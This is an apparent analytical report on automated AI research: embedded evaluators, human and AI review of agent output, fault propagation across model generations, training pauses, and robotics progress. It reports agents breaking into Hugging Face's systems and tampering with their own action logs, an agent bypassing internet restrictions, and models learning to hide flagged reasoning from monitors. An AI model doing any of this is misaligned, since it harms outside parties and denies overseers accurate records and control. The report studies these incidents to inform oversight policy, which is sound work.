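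Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They can watch a model during training instead of waiting for a report on it, which could remove much of the delay. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

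These terms are better than those for the November assessment, a separate project that began earlier. Those terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. It is still unknown how much more METR will be able to publish, because the details most useful for measuring acceleration are often the ones a company most wants to protect.

Anthropic therefore has the promised evaluators in place, but on a small scale. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture is at an early stage. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that OpenAI's chief executive had supported the idea but that the company had not yet presented its own plan.

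The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Accenture does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

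Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people are too few to audit an entire company, but measuring the pace of progress is a smaller job. METR's eleven-week assessment needed only about two and a half full-time staff, so a team of six could plausibly keep such a measurement up to date.

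The remedies work best together. A reporting law would cover companies that don't report voluntarily and would make companies' figures comparable, while auditors or embedded evaluators could check whether the figures were true. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also require certain companies to host embedded evaluators, and they compare this to the supervision of nuclear plants and banks.

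### Whether a rough measurement would be enough

People may not need precise figures to act in time. If a company knows that its research has sped up a lot, it can tighten its security or slow the research without knowing whether the pace is 1.9 or 2.2 times what it was.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's private estimate was just below its threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". So the measurement was good enough to justify a warning, but the public report gave it only as "less than two".

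A rough measurement is therefore useful only if the rule specifies how to treat uncertainty. METR's central estimate was 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If the range keeps the same proportions as the pace rises, a company that acts once the top of the range reaches 2 will act when the central estimate is about 1.3, while one that waits for the bottom to reach 2 will not act until the central estimate is about 3.1. Acting early risks a false alarm, since some analyses of Anthropic's test scores found an acceleration of only 1.1, but waiting for near certainty could use up much of the time available to respond.

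That time could be short. In the growth model behind the tenfold calculation, which assumes that AI does all of the research, the pace rises from twice today's to ten times today's in less than eight months. Only three eleven-week assessments would fit in that period, and the pace would reach about 2.7 times today's before the first was finished. A rough figure every week would then be more useful than a precise one every quarter, provided people had already decided what to do at each level. Chan and colleagues call for preparing measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

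The alternative is to slow the loop so that measurement can keep up. *Comprehension Audits* cites a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for AI research. If the lag were as long as an assessment, evaluators could finish their work before the company used the model to build its successor. The company would have to do its research without its best model for those weeks, and it would be unlikely to accept that unless its competitors had to do the same.

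## Can people supervise AI research that AI systems carry out?

People have to check the research that AI systems produce as well as measure the pace of progress, because pace doesn't show whether the work is sound. AI systems can now produce changes to code, data or experiments faster than people can read them. People read some of those changes and understand fewer still. When there is more work than people can read, the company has to either delay it or let more of it through unread.

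### How much people can read

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent finished one change an hour and a person needed ten minutes to read it, reading every change would take 5,000 reviewers at any one time. Because agents also run at night and at weekends, covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 would take about 21,000 staff.

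Anthropic's agents may work faster or slower than this, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Changes people read per hour | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| One change per agent per hour, ten minutes each | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, but an hour to understand each change | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| One change per agent per day, ten minutes each | 1,250 | about 210 |
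| One an hour, but people read a random 1% | 300 | 50 |
| One an hour, but automatic tests clear 95% | 1,500 | 250 |

Sampling makes the job manageable, but it is poor at catching rare faults. If one change in 10,000 has a serious fault, the agents produce three serious faults an hour. A 1% sample will include one about every 33 hours, and the other 99% of these faults will go through unreviewed. Sampling works better against a repeated fault. If an agent makes the same mistake 300 times, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

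Automatic tests can check every change, but they find only the kinds of fault people designed them to find. Suppose the tests send 5% of changes to human reviewers, including nine in ten of the serious faults. About seven serious faults a day would still go through unread. The reviewers would spend about 93 hours reading for each serious fault that reached them, and few people stay alert for that long when almost everything they read is fine.

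Anthropic's own monitoring is far more selective than any row of the table. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two records per 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so people see about one in one to two million through this channel. Engineers also look at the work of the agents they direct, so these 50 records are only part of human supervision at Anthropic. But at an hour each, one person could read 50 records in little more than a working week, so the company could send people many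 more.

### Code review at one company

The best evidence on what happens to review when AI output surges comes from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it adds it to the product.

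Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening about 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI is about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

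The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

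The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with such a comment still grew by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share also rose, from 11% to 32%.

Meanwhile, the usual signs of quality barely changed. Developers merged about the same proportion of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because developers would have had to undo more of the AI-written code if it had been badly broken.

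However, neither rate shows that review still worked. The merge rate would also be high if reviewers approved everything without reading it. People undo a change only after they notice something wrong, so a hidden security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain doesn't affect the rate of undone changes until much later, if at all. The company also sells software to businesses, whose staff are likely to complain when it breaks, whereas a subtle fault in an AI model's training data might produce no complaint.

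Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. On these requests, contributors who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of what happened with work done by people alone.

### Reading without understanding

A person can read and approve a change without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the output, but not to understand it.

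Supervising AI research also takes skills that people keep up by doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes a system harder to oversee partly because its operators get out of practice. Randomised experiments in programming now give this some support. *Comprehension Audits* describes the experiments, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding faults in it, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that experts forget what they already know. But every AI company will need new experts, who may never learn to do without AI the work they are supposed to check.

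*Comprehension Audits* proposes testing the people instead of the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the staff responsible, as in an oral thesis defence. The staff would have to answer without AI help. Between them, they would need a thorough grasp of the design and of what the code does, but they would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

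These audits handle volume better than reading every change, because the auditor needs to examine only a selection of research pieces, each of which may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The prospect of an audit might also make staff check more carefully. In an older experiment that the paper cites, people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more. The audits would be less effective against an AI that deliberately misled its supervisors, since staff could fluently and sincerely explain work that contained something they had missed.

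### Faults that pass to the next generation

An undetected fault matters more in AI research than in most software because the product of the research goes on to do more research. A fault could pass from one model to the next in four steps:

1. A model writes training data for its successor, grades the successor's answers, or changes the training code.
2. Some of this work is wrong. For example, the model gives high marks to answers that sound convincing but are false.
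3. Training adjusts the successor to do whatever earned high marks, so it becomes better at producing convincing false answers.
4. The successor then grades the model after it, with the same bias or a stronger one.

A misaligned model, meaning one with a goal its developers did not intend, might also favour training data that gave its successor the same goal. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar future, in which today's rare cases of misalignment become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. It also describes a better future, in which models are aligned well enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or to stop development themselves.

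Whether faults spread or die out depends on how many the checks remove. Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of a model's work and doubles with each generation. After seven generations it affects about 13%. If people and automatic checks remove 60% of it each time, it shrinks by a fifth per generation and is down to about 0.02% after seven. In this example, supervision only has to remove more than half of the fault each generation to make it shrink. But checks remove the visible faults first, so the surviving faults will increasingly be ones the checks can't detect.

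Shorter generations would also leave less time to find a fault. Seven generations take three and a half years at six months each, but only seven months at one month each. Fixing a fault is also slow, and *Comprehension Audits* points out that it can require retraining the finished model.

### How long people took to notice

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly people react when agents do something they shouldn't. Between 11 and 13 July, agents OpenAI had assigned to a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them. The agents had also tried to tamper with the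 records of their actions, as Chan and colleagues report, so investigators cannot always rely on such records.

OpenAI reacted faster the second time. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and had announced a much wider pause by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

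Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both involve conduct that outsiders or network records could reveal. A subtle flaw in training data would probably take longer to find. Even nine days could be long in a fast takeoff, because a company moving at ten times the old pace would make about three months' worth of progress in that time.

### AI that supervises AI

The main reply to these concerns is that people needn't read the work themselves, because AI can check it as fast as AI produces it. Anthropic's monitor already screens actions within seconds, and an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a real gain, because some of the best engineers in the field had missed those bugs, but the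 reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. A model that reviews its own work, or that of a closely related model, is likely to be nearer the second case. A company also can't tell how many actions a monitor should have blocked from the number it did block. It can find out only by staging harmful actions and counting how many get through.

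AI might also help by doing research on better supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with automated alignment researchers, agents running Claude that worked on an open safety problem from start to finish. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is the position people will be in if AI surpasses them. The experiment measured how much researchers could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing.

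That result is impressive, but it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The scoring also depended on having correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do often won't have those answers, so agents would have no reliable score to improve. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can speed up the parts of safety research that can be measured with a number, but much weaker evidence that AI can tell people whether a more capable AI is trustworthy.

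AI supervisors can also lose access to the reasoning they are supposed to monitor. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that text for signs of cheating or deception. This works only if the text is readable and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If developers train a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flags, it may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text but still act the same way. OpenAI has said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and they regard the reliable use of AI for oversight as an unsolved problem.

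AI will have to do most of the checking, because hiring 21,000 human reviewers is impractical. People can still choose what the AI supervisors look for, test them with staged faults, and read a sample of the work they pass as well as the work they flag. These tasks take much less human time than reading everything, but they require people who still understand the work.

### Slowing the work down

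If checking can't speed up enough, companies could slow the research. They tried this on a small scale in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they used tools. It would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer.

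Pauses this short give reviewers little time to catch up. If a company's reviewers can read only a tenth of what its agents produce, a two-week pause lets them get through less than a day and a half of backlogged output. A pause is more useful for fixing a known weakness or building a better monitor.

A pause could also free chips for safety research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The company calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. At that share, moving all of the AI research chips to safety would provide a year's worth of safety computing in about three weeks. But safety research also depends on people, and a pause doesn't give a company more of them.

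Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more lasting measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to *Comprehension Audits*, he also proposed capability checkpoints, and Lifland and colleagues proposed caps on the computing power companies may use for capabilities research. A checkpoint would stop development at an agreed level of ability until the developer had met certain conditions. Such limits could keep AI systems from producing more research than people and their tools can check, which a single pause can't do.

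The obvious objection to a pause is competition, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification is difficult because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic had already acted on its reasoning about competition in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

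Competition is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against short pauses. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead by stopping for two weeks. Competition is also a weak argument against preparing for a joint slowdown. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

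Delay does harm even if every competitor agrees to it. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, and people would die waiting for treatments that could have arrived sooner. This is a serious reason not to slow down indefinitely. However, a six-month pause would postpone those benefits by about six months, whereas a loss of control over superhuman AI might be permanent. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether developers would use the time to improve supervision. If they resumed with the same monitors and the same reviewers, they would have delayed the benefits for almost no gain.

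By late November 2026, only the first of Amodei's three steps had begun, with METR evaluators working inside Anthropic. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI but are still far from verifying each other's training runs. ETV Bharat notes that METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic over a period when Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. New models have also continued to appear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 published on 17 November, less than two months after OpenAI announced its widest pause.

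## Would faster AI research quickly produce capable robots?

Robotics researchers also write code and train models, but they have to test the results on machines that move real objects. As the roboticist Ryan Julian points out in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, a language model can explain how to bake a cake but can't bake one. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion still expect capable robots soon after powerful AI. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, none of them specify exactly what the AI would have to solve. Their reasoning is roughly:

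1. Poor software is the main thing holding robots back.
2. AI will soon do software research very fast.
3. Capable robots will therefore follow quickly.

The belief that capable robots lack only the right software is much older than today's AI. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* reports that experts in the 1950s expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two, if somebody wrote the right program. That forecast failed, but the argument is worth reconsidering because AI systems now write programs.

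### From camera images to movement

Researchers call the program that controls a robot a policy. Many leading policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to produce movements as well. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one made by the company Physical Intelligence. It works in a fast cycle:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, take pictures, and sensors report the position of every joint.
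2. A network with about 4 billion settings processes the pictures together with an instruction such as "pick up the peeler".
3. A smaller network, with 860 million settings, turns the result into 50 successive movement commands. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

Developers teach a model like this in three main ways. In a demonstration, a person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the pictures and the commands. Training then adjusts the model to give the same commands. In simulation, the model practises on a virtual robot. In reinforcement learning, it learns from the robot's own attempts.

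π0.7 also learns from poor demonstrations and from earlier models' failures. People label these recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, so the model can learn from clumsy behaviour without adopting it. When the robot goes to work, its operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

### Why real trials are slow

A programmer can run the same code test on a thousand computers at once, all starting from exactly the same state. A robot trial takes as long as the movement takes, and afterwards somebody has to put the objects back. Running several trials at the same time requires a robot for each one. Friction, lighting and the position of the objects also vary a little between trials, so researchers need many trials to tell a real improvement from luck.

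Robots also break down. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by two founders of a company that plans to rent out access to robots, notes that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and works only when all of them do. If 200 parts each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the robot would work about 82% of the time.

Robot trials can run much faster in simulation than in the real world. Eureka, a simulation-based project, ran thousands of virtual trials a minute. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 41 days and up to 30 full-time operators to run about 14,000 real trials for *RoboColosseum*. At Eureka's rate, the same number of virtual trials would take less than 15 minutes.

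### What robots can do in late 2026

Those 14,000 trials are the best broad measurement of current robots. Nguyen and colleagues tested five robot models and three general-purpose AI systems on four kinds of robot. In one part, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand, and the models got no extra training. In the other part, the five robot models trained on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks.

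Companies report higher success rates from their own tests. Generalist, a robotics company, says in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its model can learn a short task from a few seconds of demonstration, though it succeeds only 59% of the time.

| Test | Tested by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised tasks, no extra training | Nguyen and colleagues | At most 13% in any category of task |
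| The easiest improvised tasks | Nguyen and colleagues | 30.7% |
| The hardest improvised tasks | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.4% |
| 15 set tasks on three kinds of robot arm, after 100 demonstrations each | Nguyen and colleagues | 82% to 94% for the best model on each kind |
| Five set tasks on a humanoid, after 100 demonstrations each | Nguyen and colleagues | 0% for every model |
| Tasks in the training data | Ai and colleagues | Often above 90% |
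| New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | Ai and colleagues | 60% to 80% |
| Short tasks, after five minutes of data each | Generalist | 83% on average |

Robots can therefore learn a specific task well in a familiar place but mostly fail at unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places. Even the good results vary by task. After the same training, one model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers build and evaluate most systems for specified tasks, settings and robots.

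The gap between 13% and Physical Intelligence's 60% to 80% doesn't show that the company exaggerates, because it chose its own tasks and the independent trials used an older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5. Ai and colleagues also admit that their training data are so varied that they can't always tell which tasks are new. The independent trials also have a weakness, because several of their organisers helped to build one of the models, MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score among the robot models in all six categories of improvised task. However, the operators didn't know which model they were judging.

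Videos of robots are weaker evidence than either, since a video can show that a task is possible but not how often the robot failed at it. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set humanoid robots a series of household challenges, up to hanging a dress shirt and using a key. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat his test within months.

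Few robots of this kind do paid work. Generalist acknowledged that an earlier model, GEN-0, was not good enough for commercial use. The company says its next model, GEN-1, is reaching that level on some tasks, according to The Robot Report. Figure, which makes humanoids, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours. That work is useful, but it is only one task at one factory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

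### Is software the main limit?

If a person can make a robot do a task by remote control, the robot's arms, motors and cameras are good enough for that task, and it lacks only the software to replace the person. A reader of Inference Magazine used this point to answer the magazine's doubts. The reader argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well wouldn't deserve to be called the product of an intelligence explosion.

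The evidence supports the view that software is what limits robots on many ordinary tasks. Nguyen and colleagues had people steer a humanoid through 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, including folding a towel and loading a washing machine. When AI models controlled the same humanoid, it failed in all 625 trials. Because the robot was the same, the difference came from the software.

In a second comparison, software nearly matched human operators. Ai and colleagues asked ten expert operators to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for the job before. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts. π0.7, which had no data on folding laundry with those arms, succeeded in 80%.

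Progress in general-purpose AI also carries over to robots to some extent. In 901 comparisons on the same tasks, general-purpose systems got further than specialised robot models 394 times and less far 265 times. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 and 12 percentage points more of the task than the specialised models, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. So a company that improves its general model may get a better robot controller without doing much robotics research. But no system, general or specialised, was reliable.

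Remote control is a limited test of the hardware, though. Researchers choose tasks they know an operator can manage, and operators usually work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands. Most robot grippers are also much less capable than human hands.

### Touch, hands, motors and batteries

Brooks made the best-known case against a quick solution in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that people handle objects largely by touch, while companies train robots mostly on pictures, so even a huge collection of videos would lack the most important information. Engineers spent decades learning to capture sound and images before AI learned to recognise speech and objects, but they have no comparable experience capturing touch.

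Robot hands are far behind human hands in touch sensing and strength. Inference Magazine quotes an estimate that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 17 sensors on one robot hand and 94 on another. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry only 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand 4. Newer robot hands exist, and the number of sensors is a poor measure of how useful their signals are, but better software can't give a hand touch data that it lacks the sensors to collect.

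Electric motors also limit what robots can do. They are heavy for the force they produce, react slowly, and work badly at the size of a finger joint. Batteries limit how long a mobile robot can work. Unitree gives a running time of about two hours for the G1, the humanoid in the 625 failed trials, so an eight-hour shift would take four batteries. Software could save some energy by avoiding wasted movement, but it couldn't increase the battery's capacity.

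But robots can do a surprising amount without human-like hands. π0.7 folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables with simple two-fingered grippers, using pictures and joint positions but no touch sensors. Another team found that the force in a gripper's motor can partly stand in for touch, because it changes when an object starts to slip. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against robots doing everything people do with their hands than against robots doing many useful jobs.

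### The robot data gap

Robots have no store of recorded movement comparable to the text that language models learned from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the difference between this text and the data available to robots a "100,000-year data gap."

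Companies are trying to fill the gap with recordings of people. Generalist trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of real-world data, which it collected from people wearing inexpensive devices as they worked. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's point of view. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous video, and Goldberg's figure is nearly 900 times that.

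The comparison is rough, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Video contains far more detail, but much of it is repetitive, and it lacks the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movement. The more important measure is how much robots improve with each increase in data. Dyna trained versions of its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports results on 14 tasks of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively, after some additional training on robots.

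The company calls this a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance. Each tenfold increase in video added 11 points on average. If that continued, closing Goldberg's gap would take almost three more tenfold increases, which would bring the score to about 85%. Four measurements are too few to support extrapolating that far, and performance on a single task can improve abruptly. With 100,000 hours of video or less, the model never managed to turn a key in a lockbox, but with a million hours it scored 90%.

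There may be ways to improve robots besides collecting more hours of data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that more general training raises success on real robots even when the model is then trained on only 5.6 hours of data for a specific task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that adapts to a new kind of robot with 30 minutes of data. The variety of the data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 became much worse at new tasks, but removing a random fifth did far less harm.

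### Simulation and shared experience

Simulation would remove most of the delay if it were accurate enough, because developers could run as many trials as their chips allowed. But it is least accurate for the tasks robots most need to practice. SoTA Letters lists both contact between objects and the behavior of soft materials such as cloth among the things simulators tend to get wrong.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three AI coding agents to write a program that would make a robot push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real robot.

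Some developers now train a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each movement, and use it as a simulator. *DreamDojo* trains one on 44,000 hours of video of people. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, reports that results in its world model closely match real-world results. That could let a company discard bad versions of a policy without running them on a robot. But 1X improved its world model with recordings of robots at work, so the simulator still depends on real data. A world model is also likely to be least reliable for objects and movements absent from its training data.

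Fleets of working robots could supply that data. When one robot meets a new problem, its recordings can help train a model that every other robot uses, whereas each person has to learn most manual skills for themselves. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record a million hours of data in about two months. At that rate they would need about 150 years to match Goldberg's figure, but a million robots would need less than two months.

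A3, a trade association for automation, asks how companies can put enough robots to work to collect the data when the robots need that data to be useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering first, so that robots can do a narrow job profitably while they collect data. That seems realistic, but how fast the data grows would then depend on how fast companies can make and sell robots, which faster AI research wouldn't directly speed up.

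### AI agents that do robotics research

AI could speed up the research even if it can't replace the trials. In the ENPIRE project, eight identical stations each had two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. People helped set up each task. They showed the agents a few minutes of successes and failures, and checked the agents' programs for resetting the scene and judging the outcome. The agents then worked on their own, reading research papers, changing the training code, testing the result on the robot and copying good ideas from one another.

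The agents reached a 99% success rate on delicate tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre-wide holes and cutting a zip tie, but each trial allowed up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each one would also reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues deliberately count successes that took retries, because a robot that recovers from its mistakes is useful. In a factory where the first mistake ruins the part, the success rate of a single attempt would matter more.

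Adding robots sped up the work, but far from proportionally. Going from one station to eight cut the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. For block-pushing, the eight robots used about 16 robot-hours, more than three times what the single robot used. The agents spent more time reading one another's work, so each robot stood idle for longer, and computing use also rose faster than the number of robots.

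In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) calls this a crude self-improvement loop for real-world robotics. The agents improved the robots' control programs with little human help, using AI models that newer ones have since surpassed. But better pin insertion doesn't make the coding agents better at research, so the gains don't compound as they might in the software loop. The method also depends on tasks that a program can check and reset automatically. A program can easily check whether a pin is in its hole, but it would have more trouble checking whether a kitchen is clean, and it can't restore a broken plate for another attempt.

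### Dividing a cycle into software and physical time

A worked example can show how much time faster software research alone would save. Suppose a team wants to improve a robot on 20 tasks, using 100 demonstrations and 25 trials per task, as Nguyen and colleagues did. That makes 2,500 runs. If each takes three minutes, including putting the objects back, one robot needs 125 hours. Suppose also that repairs take 25 hours, and that studying the failures, writing code and training the model take another 150.

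| Change | Software hours | Physical hours | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 300 | 1 |
| Software work ten times faster | 15 | 150 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Software work instant | 0 | 150 | 150 | 2 |
| Software ten times faster, physical work 2.5 times faster | 15 | 60 | 75 | 4 |
| Software ten times faster, simulation replaces 90% of runs | 15 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 5.7 |
| Software ten times faster, eight robots share the physical work perfectly | 15 | about 19 | about 34 | 8.9 |

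If physical work takes half the time at the start, Amdahl's law implies that faster software work alone can at most double the overall speed. If physical work took 80% of the time, the limit would be a 1.25-fold speedup. The row with a 2.5-fold gain in physical work is a cautious guess at what eight robots would achieve, based on the ENPIRE team's block-pushing result. The row with simulation assumes a simulator accurate enough to replace nine in ten physical runs. Today's simulators are not that accurate for many tasks.

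Counting cycles leaves out how much each cycle achieves. A brilliant AI researcher might choose better experiments, or find a training method that needs 10 demonstrations per task instead of 100. In the worked case, that would cut the runs from 2,500 to 700 and the physical time from 150 hours to 60, without any additional robots. Generalist's results with five minutes of data suggest that such savings are possible for short tasks. The strongest argument for rapid progress is therefore that AI could reduce the number of physical trials, which matters more than speeding up the software work between them.

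### How quickly hardware could follow

A fast takeoff in software would probably improve existing robots greatly within a year or two. People can already make these robots do many tasks by remote control, and a single update can give a better control policy to every robot a company has sold. Reliability would take longer to establish than ability. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would have to run about 3,000 trials without a failure, and repeat the test whenever it changed the policy substantially.

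Robots with hands as capable as human ones would also need new parts. The British research agency ARIA is funding work on artificial skin that senses force, synthetic muscles, and magnetic drives that could replace gearboxes. According to Inference Magazine, AI is likely to help choose materials and designs but not to solve these problems from start to finish, because models that predict how a material behaves need data from real experiments.

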